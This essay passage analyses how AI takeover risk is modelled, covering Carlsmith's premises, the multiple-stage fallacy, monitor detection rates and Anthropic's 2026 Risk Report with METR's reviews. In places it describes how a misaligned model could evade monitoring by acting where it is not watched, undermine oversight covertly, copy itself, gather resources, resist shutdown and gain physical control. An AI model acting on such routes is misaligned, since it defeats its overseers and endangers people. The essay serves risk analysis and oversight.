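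The pathway for a sudden takeover is much less detailed. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that the AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The paper takes this sequence from a work of fiction. According to the paper, people who warn of a sudden takeover typically don't describe the physical pathway because they regard catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. They concentrate on preventing or aligning superintelligence, so they have less use for a model of what happens afterwards.

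That division of effort is sensible if the early safeguards work, but if they don't, someone needs to know what to protect next. The paper's historical comparison is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the army overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of military rule. The comparison leaves out how an AI on a company's servers would first get the soldiers and weapons that the generals already commanded when the coup began.

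Sienicki and Sienicki, in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, propose replacing the question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which no experiment can answer, with smaller questions that people can test. These include how often monitors detect a particular dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, and how often the response then stops it. If monitors detect the behaviour in time in 90% of cases and the response stops it in 70% of those, it is stopped in 63% of cases overall, and the AI gets past detection and response in the other 37%.

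These measurements depend on the system and the setting. A company that catches today's models 90% of the time may do much worse against a model that knows how the monitors work. Success against small incidents also doesn't show that people would recover from a global one.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery separately. If p is the chance of a global catastrophe and q is the chance of avoiding permanent disaster after one, then

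chance of permanent disaster = p(1 − q) + chance of permanent disaster without a catastrophe

The last term covers cases such as people gradually and irreversibly handing over control. The formula also helps to avoid the mistake of judging a safeguard only by its effect on q, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Suppose p is 10% and q is 80%, so the first term is 2%. A new safeguard then prevents many of the milder catastrophes and a few of the worst ones, which reduces p to 4.5% and the first term to 1.5%. The world is safer, even though q has fallen to 67%.

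In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues examined the last step of the path, extinction itself. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these ways, but they couldn't rule it out either.

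Killing everyone would be hard partly because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 alive. The RAND team concluded that an AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. People can watch for the last of these. The study doesn't settle how likely a takeover is, since an AI could rule people without killing them all.

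### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a probability to each step. The argument concerns events by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
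| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| AIs that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AIs in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

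In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The original numbers for the last four premises multiply to only 9.9%, so even certainty about the first two wouldn't have brought the total above 10%. Carlsmith had probably also become more worried about later premises.

The fifth premise covers most of the path to power. Carlsmith gives it a 40% probability because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the defeat of humanity. After such a disaster, governments might ban some systems or agree on rules that had seemed impossible. But by then people would already have ignored smaller warnings, which is a reason to doubt that they would respond well.

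A single figure of 40% is hard to check against evidence about banks, armies or factories. If it covered four links with equal chances, an AI that reached this stage would need about an 80% chance of getting past each one. Someone who thinks an AI would easily find money but rarely get an army could then dispute one of the four numbers instead of the whole 40%.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact result. It ranges from about 1% to about 40% with low and high estimates for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. He also points out that the people who discuss AI risk with him most are mainly those who already worry about it. The numbers are still useful because readers can replace any of them and see how the result changes.

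### Too many stages, or too many paths

A simpler example shows how such calculations go wrong. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of getting past each of the five links, given that it has got past the earlier ones. Its chance of completing the path is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

The result depends heavily on the probability chosen for each stage. At 60% per stage the total is 7.8%, and at 80% it is 33%. It also depends on how many stages someone divides the path into. Ten stages at 50% each give 0.1%, although splitting a stage in two doesn't make it any less likely. To keep the total unchanged, each half of a 50% stage needs a probability of about 71%, and people are often reluctant to assign probabilities that high to events they find strange.

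In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver made a calculation of this kind about Donald Trump. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that a forecast of 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives four stages has probably shown some strength that will help him in the fifth. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

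The same thing can happen with an AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is strong enough to get past each link 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is so weak that it gets past each link only 10% of the time. Its chance of getting past any one link, considered alone, is 50%. But its chance of getting past all five is 29.5%, because a strong AI gets past all five 59% of the time and a weak one almost never does. Once it has got past two links, the probability that it is strong rises to about 99%, and its chance of getting past the third rises to 89%. Multiplying five separate estimates of 50% gives 3.1%, which is too low by a factor of about nine.

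Dependence between steps can also work against the AI. If it stole money conspicuously to pay for its servers, people would be looking for it when it tried to get weapons. The estimate of its chance of getting them should then be lower than for an AI that had stayed hidden.

People who think takeover is likely tend to make a different mistake, which is to overlook the steps their scenarios share. Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that critics often attack one scenario when AI could become dangerous in many ways. For example, it might improve itself suddenly, or people might gradually hand it control. Refuting one scenario leaves the others. Sotala is right, but the number of scenarios matters less if they all depend on the same steps.

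Suppose there are five paths, each with five links and a 50% chance at every link. The chance that at least one of them succeeds depends on how many links they share:

| Links that all five paths share | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 14.7% |
| The first | 13.8% |
| The first two | 12.2% |
| The first three | 9.5% |
| The first four | 6.1% |
| All five | 3.1% |

Five stories that differ only in how the AI holds on to power therefore add much less than five stories that differ from the beginning. Many published scenarios begin the same way, with a company automating its research and failing to notice that its AI has dangerous goals.

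The shared links are also good places for safeguards. If the five paths share only the first link, halving the chance of that link cuts the total from 13.8% to 6.9%, while halving the chance of a later link on one path cuts it only to 12.6%.

A stronger version of Sotala's argument lets the AI switch methods partway along a path. If it has two independent ways past each link, each with a 50% chance, it gets past a link 75% of the time and completes the path 24% of the time. With two complete paths that it couldn't combine, it would succeed only 6% of the time. Flexibility therefore helps an AI much more than a second fixed plan. The 24% figure depends on a failed first attempt not alerting anyone before the second, and an account of the path should include reasons to believe this.

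### A claim that outsiders have reviewed

The best recent example of this kind of analysis is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the systems the company had already built as of 15 July, including an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. It considers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help to bring about a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or influencing decisions inside a major government. Most of the eight involve gaining access or avoiding detection, and a developer can do more about those than about armies.

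Anthropic supports its conclusion that the risk was low with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there was none only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

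The company also describes a chain of events that would protect it. A model trying to do harm would probably try several times, some attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. Suppose half of all attempts happen in monitored places and the monitors catch 30% of those. The company would then have a 15% chance of catching a model that tried once, rising to about 80% for one that tried ten times. But a model that knew which places weren't monitored could make any number of attempts there without the monitors catching it.

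METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, assessed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

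This was a fairly small review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

A model that can't carry out the later steps of the path isn't an immediate threat to humanity, even if its goals are bad and its monitors are careless. But the next model may be better at those steps, and then this reason for confidence will weaken even if no one at the company makes a mistake. If confidence had rested mainly on safeguards, evidence that they still worked could have reassured people about the next model too.

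A second review, published in November, shows how soon that can matter. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The first link may therefore have been getting stronger while Anthropic's safety case depended on it being weak.

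Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but several use phrases such as "somewhat likely", which one reader could take to mean 55% and another 80%. The claims would be easier to test if Anthropic gave numbers, or stated what it would expect to see if a claim were false.

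### What more detail can't do

More detail doesn't always improve a person's judgement. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the forecasters rated it about three times as likely.

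Readers can make the same mistake with a scenario such as *AI 2027*. Each month of the story explains the next, so the ending may feel more likely as details accumulate, even though each detail is another thing that could turn out differently. Readers can avoid this by treating the scenario as a list of claims to check and asking how likely the ending would be without the story.

Detail also makes people forget what is missing. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree thought that "all other problems" would account for 7.8% of failures. Others saw a tree without three main branches, including the ignition system. They should have raised that figure to about 47%, but raised it only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

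This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's seventh claim, that its threat modelling is sufficient. A list of eight pathways can look complete to the people who wrote it, just as the shortened tree looked complete to the mechanics. An account of a takeover should include a branch for routes that nobody has listed, and deliberately assign that branch a probability. Pimpale similarly puts "unknown unknowns" last on a list of routes to investigate.

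Some details would also be dangerous to publish. A writer can usually leave them out and still say that a step would take a large factory, two years and several hundred workers who keep it secret. Where the crucial evidence is itself dangerous or commercially secret, a trusted reviewer can examine it privately. But the public then has to take the most important part on trust, as METR's work with Anthropic shows.

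### Which observations would change people's minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its views much, and by the end the typical worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the typical sceptic gave 0.12%.

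The two groups largely agreed on the first link. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Nearly all of the difference between 20% and 0.12% therefore came from what they expected to happen after that.

Part of the disagreement was about time. When the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the two groups' typical estimates were 40% and 30%. Many sceptics apparently thought that people could lose control of the world to AI, but much later than the worried group feared. The two groups would find almost nothing to disagree about in an account that leaves out how long each step takes.

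The most useful question the participants found about the near future was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The break-ins of 2026 answer only a small part of this question, but evaluators can test the rest directly. But they expected the answer to resolve only a small part of their disagreement, since an AI that could do all three would still have to get past governments and armies.
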